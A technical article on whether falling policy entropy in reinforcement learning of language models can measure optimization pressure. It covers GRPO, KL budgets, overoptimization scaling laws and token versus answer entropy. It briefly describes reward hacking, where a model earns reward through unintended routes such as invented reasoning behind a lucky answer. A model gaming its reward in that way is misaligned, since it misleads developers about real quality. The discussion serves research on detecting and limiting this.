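# Falling policy entropy as a measure of optimization pressure in reinforcement learning of language models

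## Optimization pressure and policy entropy

Policy entropy measures how uncertain a language model is about the next piece of text it will produce. Engineers commonly log it when they train a model by reinforcement learning, a method in which the model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that well-rewarded answers become more likely. Entropy usually falls during such training, often sharply and early. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the fall as a trade of uncertainty for reward. If that is right, the size of the fall might measure how hard training has pushed the model toward its reward, and developers might set a limit on it, stopping or changing a run once entropy has fallen by that amount. Whether entropy can be used this way depends partly on what "how hard"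 means, and researchers use the phrase for several different quantities.

### One step of reinforcement learning

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution over next tokens, and so over whole responses. The *starting model* is the policy before reinforcement learning.

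In a training step, the system samples several responses to each prompt in a batch and scores each response with a reward. It then converts the rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each response scored than the average for its prompt. Finally, it adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the tokens in responses with positive advantages and lower it for those with negative ones. The next step samples from the updated policy. Cui and colleagues sampled 8 responses to each of 512 prompts in every round of sampling, for a total of 4,096 responses per round.

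The reward can come from a program or from another model. A *verifiable reward* comes from a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running tests on code. A *reward model* is a neural network that developers train on human comparisons between pairs of responses to output a single score. Both are stand-ins for what the developers want. Cui and colleagues chose verifiable tasks to avoid *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward in ways the designers did not intend. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, are less confident in such tasks, because a program that checks only the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

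Much of the work on entropy uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against the others in a group generated for the same prompt. A response's advantage is A = (r − mean) / std, where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group's rewards. If 2 of 8 responses are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. When all 8 responses are right, or all are wrong, the rewards don't distinguish between them, and Cui and colleagues filter out such prompts.

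GRPO limits large updates by clipping, a method taken from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For each token, it computes ρ, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the sample. It then maximizes min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where A is the advantage. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability exceeds 1.2 times the old value, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability drops below 0.8 times the old value. Practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps on a batch before they reset the old policy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Clipping therefore restrains how fast the policy changes but doesn't limit how much it can change over a whole run.

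### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a next-token distribution is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. If four tokens are equally likely and no other token is possible, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39 nats. If the four probabilities are instead 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 0.17 nats, which is the entropy of a choice among roughly 1.2 equally likely tokens. A distribution that puts all its probability on one token has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value.

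*Token entropy*, the figure that training systems usually log, is the average of this quantity over the positions of sampled responses. *Sequence entropy* is the uncertainty over complete responses to a prompt, and *answer entropy* is the uncertainty over final answers, with all responses that reach the same answer counted together. A model that can write the same proof in fifty wordings may have high sequence entropy and an answer entropy of zero. *Entropy collapse* is a fall in token entropy to near zero, usually early in training.

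Entropy describes a single distribution. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two, and in this setting it measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the starting model, which then carries the name *reference model*:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)].

Here x is a prompt and y is a response sampled from the trained policy. The KL divergence is the average, over these responses, of the log of the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the starting model's. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows large when training puts substantial probability on text that was unlikely under the starting model. If training takes the four equally likely tokens above to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the KL divergence at that position is 1.22 nats. If one token instead starts at 0.97 and training moves that 0.97 to a different token, the entropy stays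 at 0.17 nats while the KL divergence reaches 4.39 nats.

Developers who train on human preferences often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. Lambert notes that such penalties have become less common with the shift to verifiable rewards, and that many training setups for reasoning models omit them. Cui and colleagues set the penalty to zero by default. Entropy is appealing partly because a system can compute it from the current policy alone, whereas KL divergence requires a second model to score the same text.

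### Three meanings of optimization pressure

*Optimization pressure* usually refers to how hard training has pushed a policy toward high-reward outputs. The term has no agreed definition, and the literature uses it in at least three senses, which can be called effort, distance and selection.

Effort is the amount of training done, measured in gradient steps, sampled responses or computing time. It is easy to record, but a thousand steps at a very small learning rate may barely change the model.

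Distance is how far the policy has moved from the starting model, usually measured in KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) loosely uses both "optimization effort" and "optimization pressure" for a limit on KL divergence, although a policy can move the same distance with very different amounts of computation.

Selection is how improbable the achieved result would have been without optimization. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) measures this in bits. It starts with a measure over all possible outcomes that describes the unoptimized case, and finds the share of that measure on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The optimization power is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of that share. For a language model, a natural measure is the starting model's distribution over responses. If only 1 in 1,024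 of the starting model's responses would earn a reward at least as high as the trained policy's response does, that response represents 10 bits of selection.

With pass-or-fail rewards, this quantity has a low ceiling. If the starting model solves a problem one time in four, a correct answer represents 2 bits no matter how long training continues, although the entropy and the KL divergence may keep changing. Selection is also hard to estimate when success is rare, because it takes many samples from the starting model to see a success at all. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems. One reader of his post objected that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials, and another proposed keeping "power" for the result and using "effort", or "pressure", for the resources the search uses. A later post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023),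 reviews several proposed measures.

### Overoptimization

Developers want to measure optimization pressure because too much of it can lower the quality of a model's responses. They can track the reward throughout training, but the reward only stands in for quality, and checking quality itself often means paying people to judge responses. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to Wang and colleagues, a high reward goes together with real quality early in training, until strong optimization moves the policy toward kinds of response that were rare in the evaluator's own training data. *Overoptimization* is when the reward keeps rising while quality falls. A reliable measure of pressure would let developers decide in advance how far to optimize, and stop before quality falls without collecting new human judgments at every checkpoint.

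*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this effect. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. Gao et al. had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used the labels to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. They used two optimization methods, PPO without a KL penalty and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

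The proxy score kept rising, and at high KL divergence it grew roughly in line with the square root of the divergence. The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, and

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n.

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning and at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n. The coefficient β shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so a larger proxy allowed more optimization before the gold score began to fall. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it then held in a new experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

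These results made KL divergence look like a natural budget, and Gao and colleagues described it as "a resource to be spent". With the method fixed, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence. But divergence was not comparable across methods. In best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so effort, distance and selection all rise together in a known way. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach both the gains and the damage. Gao and colleagues advised against using KL divergence to compare amounts of optimization between algorithms, because some changes to a policy add divergence but are unrelated to the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little divergence.

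The experiment could not show where human labels differ from what people want, because its gold standard was itself a model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same kind of curve in methods that train the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses, and the reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

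Aouad and colleagues later studied how large the KL budget should be. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the trained policy can diverge from the starting policy by at most K nats. For any positive number t, the expected gain in true reward over the starting policy is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Minimizing over t gives a bound of σ√(2K), so 2 nats allow a gain of at most 2 standard deviations and 8 nats at most 4. The number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, M, also limits the gain, and under both limits the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K). Divergence beyond roughly log M adds no further gain and risks overoptimization, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 extra nats.

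Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, under best-of-n and without label noise, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the logarithm is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of samples from the starting model, leaving policy training to future work.

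### Four tests for a budget

The history of KL divergence suggests four tests that any measure of optimization pressure, including policy entropy, would have to meet before developers could use it to ration that pressure.

1. Specificity: the measure moves with optimization pressure and with little else. KL divergence falls short to the extent that changes unrelated to the reward add to it.
2. Comparability: the same reading means the same thing in different runs. Gao and colleagues found that a given KL divergence meant one thing under PPO and another under best-of-n. The work of Aouad and colleagues adds that a divergence which is safe with 300,000 comparisons behind the reward model may be excessive with 600.
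3. Resolution: the measure keeps changing by readable amounts for as long as training continues to push. KL divergence rose steadily throughout the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues. Entropy has a floor at zero, and a run that comes close to the floor early has little of the scale left.
4. Tracking harm: the measure changes along with the damage that the budget is supposed to limit, whether that is lower quality, reward hacking or a loss of variety in the responses. A count of gradient steps never runs out of scale, but a thousand steps against an accurate reward and a thousand against a faulty one give the same count. Even KL divergence needed calibration here, because the point at which the gold score turned down depended on the size of the proxy reward model.

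## What the logged entropy figure measures and leaves out

To log token entropy, a training system samples responses to a batch of prompts and runs each response back through the model. At every position the system computes the entropy of the full next-token distribution, including the tokens that the model could have drawn but didn't. It then averages over the positions in each response, over the responses to each prompt and over the prompts in the batch. For one prompt x, the result is

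H_tok(x) = E[(1/T) Σ h(s_t)],

where T is the length of the response, s_t is the prompt together with the text before position t, and h(s_t) is the entropy of the next-token distribution at that point. The expectation is over responses sampled from the policy, and the unit is nats per token. Engineers have to settle several details of this calculation, and each can change the figure while the model stays the same.

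### Settings that change the figure

A system that computes entropy after applying a low sampling temperature or top-p sampling will log much lower values than one that uses the full distribution. Temperature divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities, and values below 1 sharpen the distribution. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to p. At a temperature of 0.6, the entropy of the earlier four-token distribution of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 drops from 0.17 to 0.013 nats. With top-p at 0.95, only the first token remains and the entropy is zero. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, include the temperature in their definition of token entropy, although they sampled at a temperature of 1, where it has no effect.

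Even if the system always computes entropy from the full distribution, the sampling settings determine which text it scores. At a low temperature the model seldom samples an unlikely token, so the average leaves out most of the text that would have followed one. The figure also depends on when it is calculated. Wang and colleagues took 16 gradient steps on each batch, and after the first step the policy differs from the one that generated the responses. Their definition uses the updated policy's entropy on the older policy's text.

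The choice of prompts can affect measured entropy more than training does. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured entropy on five mathematics benchmarks for several models before and after reinforcement learning. One trained model, DAPO-32B, had a token entropy of 0.19 nats on AMC23, a set of competition problems, and 0.44 nats on Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems. Training had changed its average over all five benchmarks by only 0.11 nats. The mix of prompts can also change during a run. Some systems, including the one used by Cui and colleagues, discard prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong. As the model improves, the set of remaining prompts changes, and the average entropy over them changes with it.

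The entropy figure also depends on how much weight long responses get. Suppose one response has 100 tokens at 0.5 nats each and another has 900 tokens at 0.2 nats each. Averaging within each response first gives 0.35 nats, while pooling all 1,000 tokens gives 0.23. Wu and colleagues average within responses first, while Wang and colleagues plot overall entropy averaged over all tokens. Pooling can give wrong responses extra weight if they are longer. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) found that wrong responses were longer on average than correct ones in two small Qwen models, both before and after training.

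Computing the full distribution at every position takes a lot of memory, because a vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens. A estimate that needs less memory uses only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens. Entropy is the expected value of −log p(v), so the average of −log p over sampled tokens approaches it as the sample grows. An estimate from a single token is very noisy. In the four-token example above, −log p is 0.03 in 97% of draws and 4.61 in the rest, which gives a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.78. Averaging over a batch of several thousand responses removes most of this noise.

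Two biases remain no matter how large the batch is. If the tokens are sampled from a distribution q but their log-probabilities are computed under another distribution π, the average negative log-probability approaches the entropy of q plus the KL divergence of q from π, so a mismatch between the sampling and training software can appear in the log as additional entropy. The second, smaller bias comes from dividing by response length, because an unusual token can make a response longer or shorter.

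### From tokens to whole responses

Rewards usually apply to complete responses, while the logged figure is an average per token. The chain rule of entropy connects them. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. Taking expectations gives

H(Y | x) = E[Σ h(s_t)],

where Y is the complete response and the sum runs over all its positions, including the token that ends it. Sequence entropy is the expected sum of the token entropies, and the logged figure divides each response's sum by its length. The identity holds only if the responses come from the same distribution that supplies the entropies. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and adding up entropies computed at a temperature of 1 gives the sequence entropy of neither distribution.

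Changes in response length can make the average entropy per token and the total entropy per response move in opposite directions. Suppose a model initially writes 100-token responses averaging 0.5 nats per token, for a total of 50 nats. After training, it writes 300-token responses averaging 0.2 nats per token, for a total of 60. The logged average has fallen by 60%, but the uncertainty over complete responses has risen by 20%. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks can change response length by a similar factor.

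### Token entropy compared with answer entropy

Wu and colleagues compared token entropy and answer entropy in five models trained with verifiable rewards. They sampled 32 responses to each question at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. They measured token entropy by scoring each response with the model that wrote it. They calculated answer entropy from the extracted final answers as −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the 32 responses that gave a particular answer. The table shows their averages over the five benchmarks. The DeepSeek starting models are small models that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning written by its larger R1 model.

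| Starting model → trained model | Token entropy (nats) | Answer entropy (nats) | Response length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B → ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 10,422 → 6,479 | 54.5 → 65.4 |
| DeepSeek-7B → AceReason-7B | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 7,745 → 6,995 | 69.2 → 75.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B → Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 7,745 → 10,096 | 69.2 → 74.7 |
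| DeepSeek-14B → AceReason-14B | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 6,755 → 8,697 | 75.4 → 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 1,426 → 4,989 | 43.0 → 61.3 |

Token entropy rose in ProRL-1.5B and DAPO-32B and fell in the other three models, while answer entropy fell in all five on every benchmark. DAPO-32B had by far the largest gain in accuracy, so using a fall in token entropy as the sign of optimization would give the wrong direction for that model. The two measures also rank Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-7B differently, although both models had the same starting point. On all five benchmarks, Skywork-OR1-7B has lower token entropy but slightly higher answer entropy.

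Multiplying average token entropy by average response length roughly estimates the total entropy of a response, though it can differ from the true average total. For ProRL-1.5B, the estimate falls by about 27%, from 4,600 to 3,400 nats, because responses became much shorter even though token entropy rose. For DAPO-32B, it grows more than fivefold, from about 260 to 1,450 nats. DAPO-32B's uncertainty rose per token and over whole responses but fell sharply for final answers.

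The answer figures also have weaknesses. With 32 samples, estimated answer entropy cannot exceed log 32, or 3.47 nats, and the estimate tends to be too low when many answers are rare. Wu and colleagues also count all responses without a final answer as the same answer, so a change in the number of unfinished responses can change the estimate. Because they compared finished models with different training recipes, their results cannot explain why token entropy rose in two of the models.

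Kim and colleagues used larger samples of 256 responses per question and grouped the questions by difficulty. They studied a public model that other researchers had trained from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they trained themselves with GRPO. Answer entropy fell in both models at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the starting model almost never solved.

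On those hardest questions, a narrower range of answers did not mean more correct ones. Of the test questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model got right 1 to 4 times in 256 attempts, 61% stayed in that range after training and 17% dropped to no correct answers. Kim and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on wrong answers. They suggest that easier questions drive the updates, because a hard question contributes nothing when every sampled response is wrong. Answer entropy thus measures how much training has concentrated the answers, whether or not they are right.

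### Uneven changes across tokens

An average over tokens also hides which tokens changed. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, generate more than a million tokens in response to competition problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672 nats. The top fifth therefore contributes at least 0.13 nats to the average, and the lower half contributes at most 0.005. Words that often begin a new step in an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "because", tended to have high entropy, while word endings and fragments of code or formulas tended to have low entropy. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy positions "forking tokens".

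The positions with the highest entropy mostly stayed the same during training. Wang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in a token's probability before clipping. They sampled 16 responses to each benchmark question from the final model, scored the same text with earlier checkpoints, and marked the 20% of positions with the highest entropy under each. At step 1,360, when training had converged, 86.67% of the marked positions were the same as under the base model. Two unrelated selections of this size would share about 20%. Entropy also rose most at the positions where it had been highest, so this run, like the DAPO-32B model, doesn't fit the usual pattern of decline.

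Wang and colleagues then tested whether the forks matter for learning. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes using gradients from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks from 66.6% to 70.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 61.4% to 64.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the difference was half a point. Training that model on only the other 80% of tokens sharply reduced its performance. A Llama model also scored higher when trained on only the high-entropy tokens, but both versions scored so low that Wang and colleagues consider this result less convincing.

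If most of the learning happens at a fifth of the positions, the many nearly certain tokens elsewhere dilute the relevant changes in the logged average. More formatting or longer formulas would lower the average even if every decision stayed as uncertain as before. One response is to measure entropy only at selected positions. Skywork AI's *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes tracking entropy at the tokens that begin a stretch of reasoning, and using it to choose checkpoints, for a model that reasons about images.

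### Splitting entropy by outcome and strategy

A fall in entropy might mean that the model makes fewer kinds of mistake, that it words its solutions more uniformly, or that it has lost some of the correct methods it used to find. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, derive a formula that separates these cases. Let R be 1 if the verifier accepts a response's final answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability of acceptance. Since the response determines R,

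H(Y | x) = H(R | x) + p H(Y | R = 1, x) + (1 − p) H(Y | R = 0, x).

H(R | x) is the uncertainty about whether the model will succeed, and it is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. The remaining terms measure the variety among successful responses and among failed ones, weighted by the probabilities of success and failure.

The variety of successful responses can be split again. Yu and colleagues first set apart the accepted responses with faulty derivations. For the valid ones, let Z be the solution strategy. Then

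H(Y | valid) = H(Z | valid) + E[H(Y | Z, valid)].

H(Z | valid) measures the uncertainty over strategies, and the expectation measures the variation in how the model writes out a given strategy. If a model has always solved a problem by algebra and starts laying out the algebra the same way each time, only the variation within the strategy falls. If it used to solve the problem by either algebra or geometry and now uses only algebra, H(Z | valid) falls. Both identities are exact as long as each response has one definite outcome, validity and strategy.

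Even the uncertainty about success is an unreliable guide to optimization pressure, as an example from Wu and colleagues shows. A model gives a wrong response with probability 0.9 and a correct one with probability 0.1, so the entropy is 0.325 nats. Training multiplies the odds of the correct response by nine, which makes the two equally likely and raises the entropy to 0.693 nats. Multiplying the odds by nine again makes the correct response 90% likely and returns the entropy to 0.325 nats. Answer entropy would also rise and then fall on a question to which the model usually gives the same wrong answer.

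Token entropy equals the success rate times the average for successful responses, plus the failure rate times the average for failed ones. If successful responses average 0.2 nats per token and failed ones 0.4, an increase in the success rate from 25% to 75% lowers the logged figure from 0.35 to 0.25 nats, even though the average within each group stays the same.

Yu and colleagues tested these ideas on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each with six methods on the same 8,000 problems, with eight responses per prompt:

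- GRPO and DAPO;
- Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, two methods by Cui and colleagues that restrain the small share of token updates responsible for most of the entropy loss;
- EP-GRPO, which adjusts advantages according to entropy;
- GTPO, which limits the growth of entropy.

Failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones at all 12 endpoints. Part of that gap could come from hard questions, which produce more failures and may also leave the model more uncertain throughout. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within questions that had at least eight successful and eight failed responses, which left 40 to 57 questions per endpoint. The gap remained at all 12 endpoints, and its confidence interval excluded equality for all but the two GTPO models. The composition effect in the example above is therefore likely to be real, and part of the entropy drop in a typical log may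 reflect a higher success rate.

The accuracy rankings did not follow entropy. With the 3-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the best average accuracy over five benchmarks, 27.8%. KL-Cov kept more entropy and reached 23.4%, although it came first at 7 billion parameters with 35.7%. These rankings are fragile because two of the five benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either raises the average by 0.67 points. GTPO provides stronger evidence. Its entropy was close to zero after a quarter of training, yet its final accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH500 was 61.0% at the smaller scale and 71.0% at the larger, compared with 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO.

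GTPO, however, lost the most variety at both model sizes. Yu and colleagues sampled responses to a fixed set of 200 prompts, sorted the valid solutions by strategy and computed the effective number of strategies, exp(H(Z | valid)), as a share of the starting model's value. Every trained model with a reported figure had lost some variety. The share retained ranged from 83.7% (GTPO) to 99.9% at 3 billion parameters, and from 85.9% (GTPO) to 96.2% at 7 billion. GTPO also had the lowest pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled responses is correct. It fell from 92.8% in the starting model to 85.6% at the smaller size, and from 94.8% to 89.6% at the larger. An almost complete collapse of token entropy therefore accompanied a loss of correct strategies. Above that extreme, the logged figure was a poor guide to variety. Clip-Cov, for example, had low entropy but retained 96.0% of the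 starting model's variety at the smaller size.

Trained models that retained more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across six models at the smaller scale and 1.00 across five at the larger. Yu and colleagues call this link exploratory. One of the 12 runs, Clip-Cov on the larger model, failed. Its accuracy dropped to 0.2% by step 4,000 as its responses ran up to the length limit, so the strategy and accuracy results use a checkpoint from step 3,600.

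A formula by Cui and colleagues, which relates changes in entropy to the covariance between token probabilities and updates, correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints. In failed responses, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 93% of the contributions that lower entropy, compared with 5% to 13% in successful responses. These ranges exclude GTPO, where tied values blur the cut-off.

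Yu and colleagues ran each method once per model size, so some of the differences between methods may be chance. Both models belong to the Qwen2.5 family. The researchers trained only LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights), which may affect entropy differently from training the whole model. They used a language model to judge whether derivations were valid, with human checks on a sample. They also did not estimate the variation within strategies, so they cannot determine how much of the fall in entropy was harmless standardization of wording.

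### Which entropy to use for measuring pressure

For tasks with short answers that a program can compare, answer entropy is the best candidate. It fell in all 25 model-benchmark comparisons by Wu and colleagues, and at every difficulty level in the study by Kim and colleagues. In the table above, the five models rank in the same order by fall in answer entropy as by gain in accuracy. Part of that agreement is automatic, because correct responses to a question share one answer, and more responses give that answer as accuracy rises.

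Answer entropy can have a small range, though. On AMC23, DeepSeek-14B began at only 0.14 nats and AceReason-14B ended at 0.06, so on easy questions it has little room to fall as training continues. Measuring it also requires dozens of samples per question, and essays or conversations have no final answer to compare. For such tasks, token entropy is the practical choice, and developers should log it with response length. If the reward is pass-or-fail, they should also record token entropy separately for successful and failed responses.

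Either reading needs a fixed set of prompts outside the training data, with the same temperature, number of samples and length limit at every checkpoint. For DAPO-32B, entropy differed by 0.25 nats between two benchmarks, more than twice the average change that training produced in that model. If the prompts change between checkpoints, a developer could mistake the effect of harder questions for recovered entropy, or the effect of easier ones for optimization pressure. Such a check can be small. Yu and colleagues sampled 200 fixed prompts at the start and at four later points. The starting model's entropy on the same prompts is the baseline for measuring the fall.

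## Why training on reward lowers entropy, and why low entropy slows training

With no penalty or bonus added to the reward, a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt can be optimal. The expected reward for a prompt, Σ π(y) r(y), is an average of the rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest reward. A policy that puts all its probability on one best response reaches that maximum with zero entropy. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, mention this as a trivial fact about finite decision problems.

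Zero entropy is seldom the only optimum, however. With a pass-or-fail reward, a policy could spread its probability evenly over a thousand correct responses and still earn the full reward, with a sequence entropy of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Entropy usually falls because of how the individual updates work.

### The entropy change in one update

A language model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

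π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b),

where z_a is the logit of token a and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose an update changes each logit z_a by a small amount δ_a. The effect on entropy follows in three steps.

1. The log-probability of token a changes by about δ_a − m, where m = Σ π(b) δ_b is the average logit change under the policy. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore changes nothing.
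2. The probability of token a changes by about π(a)(δ_a − m).
3. Since H = −Σ π(a) log π(a), entropy changes by about −Σ (log π(a) + 1) π(a)(δ_a − m). The probability changes add up to zero, so the 1 drops out.

What remains is a covariance under the policy:

ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) log π(a) (δ_a − m) = −Cov(log π(a), δ_a).

Entropy falls when a policy update tends to raise the logits of tokens that were already likely, and rises when it tends to raise the logits of unlikely tokens. Cui and colleagues adapted this result from a blog post by Jiacai Liu.

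To find δ_a, Cui and colleagues assume a *tabular* policy, in which every token in every context has its own logit that training can adjust separately. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to a logit is then π(a)A(a), where A(a) is the token's advantage. An ordinary policy-gradient step with learning rate η changes the logit by ηπ(a)A(a), so

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), π(a)A(a)).

The *natural* policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution instead of the parameters. This removes the factor π(a) from the logit change and gives

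ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), A(a)).

Developers rarely use the natural gradient on language models because it takes a lot of computation. Cui and colleagues still use its formula to score individual tokens, reasoning that PPO, like the natural gradient, limits how far the distribution can move.

### A three-token example

Suppose a policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the most likely token earns a reward of 1. The policy's entropy is 0.898 nats, its average reward is 0.6, and the advantages are 0.4, −0.6 and −0.6. A natural-gradient step with η = 0.1 changes the logits by 0.04, −0.06 and −0.06. The covariance between these changes and the log-probabilities is 0.023, so entropy falls by about 0.023 nats. If only the least likely token earns the reward instead, the covariance is −0.014 and entropy rises by about 0.014 nats.

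| Probability of the rewarded token | Its probability after a natural-gradient step | Entropy change, natural gradient (nats) | Entropy change, ordinary gradient (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.624 | −0.023 | −0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.321 | +0.009 | +0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | +0.014 | +0.002 |

All of these steps optimize the reward with the same learning rate, but only one lowers entropy. The change in entropy depends on whether the reward favors tokens that were already likely, as well as on the strength of the update. Under the ordinary gradient, the increase from rewarding the rarest token shrinks to 0.002 nats, because the model seldom samples that token and so seldom learns from it.

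If training keeps rewarding the rarest token, entropy eventually starts to fall again, as in the earlier example from Wu and colleagues. It returns to its starting value of 0.898 nats when the token's probability reaches about 0.63.

Training can also favour one correct answer over another that earns the same reward. Suppose the 0.6 and 0.3 tokens in the example are both correct. A natural-gradient step raises their logits equally, so one stays twice as likely as the other, and entropy approaches 0.64 nats as the wrong token's probability falls to zero. An ordinary gradient step raises the logit of the likelier token twice as much, so the ratio between them grows as long as the policy makes errors.

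### Covariance in training runs

Cui and colleagues tested the ordinary-gradient formula on Qwen2.5-7B. They used GRPO with samples from the current policy and no clipping, and treated each whole response as a single action. For each prompt, they computed the covariance across the group of responses, with log-probabilities divided by response length, then averaged the results over the batch.

The covariance and the loss of entropy per step moved together, both large early in training and then settling at a lower level. The covariance stayed positive throughout, which fits the continuing decline in entropy. Cui and colleagues say in their abstract that the two quantities "matched exactly", but in the body they claim only that the curves behave very similarly. The weaker claim is the right one, because replacing tokens with whole responses and dividing by length changes the scale of the covariance.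 The test can therefore confirm the direction and timing of the changes but not their size. The later study by Yu, Li and Wu also supports the predicted direction, which was correct for 42 of 44 changes.

Cui and colleagues also sorted the training prompts into three groups by success rate and found that easier prompts had a higher covariance. On problems that a model usually solves, its likely responses tend to be correct, so the reward reinforces what the model already prefers. On hard problems, a likely response is not reliably better than an unlikely one. Entropy should therefore fall fastest on the easiest prompts, where the model has the least left to learn.

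The net covariance across tokens is a small difference between large positive and negative contributions. For each token in the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues multiplied the log-probability's deviation from the batch average by the advantage's deviation from its own average. The products averaged 0.003 over all tokens, 5.654 over the top 0.02%, 1.385 over the top 2% and 0.152 over the top half. The bottom half must therefore have averaged about −0.146, nearly cancelling the top half. The top 0.02% alone contributed the equivalent of roughly two fifths of the net figure. A modest shift in which tokens the reward favours could therefore change how fast entropy falls, or even make it rise, with little change in the total amount of updating.

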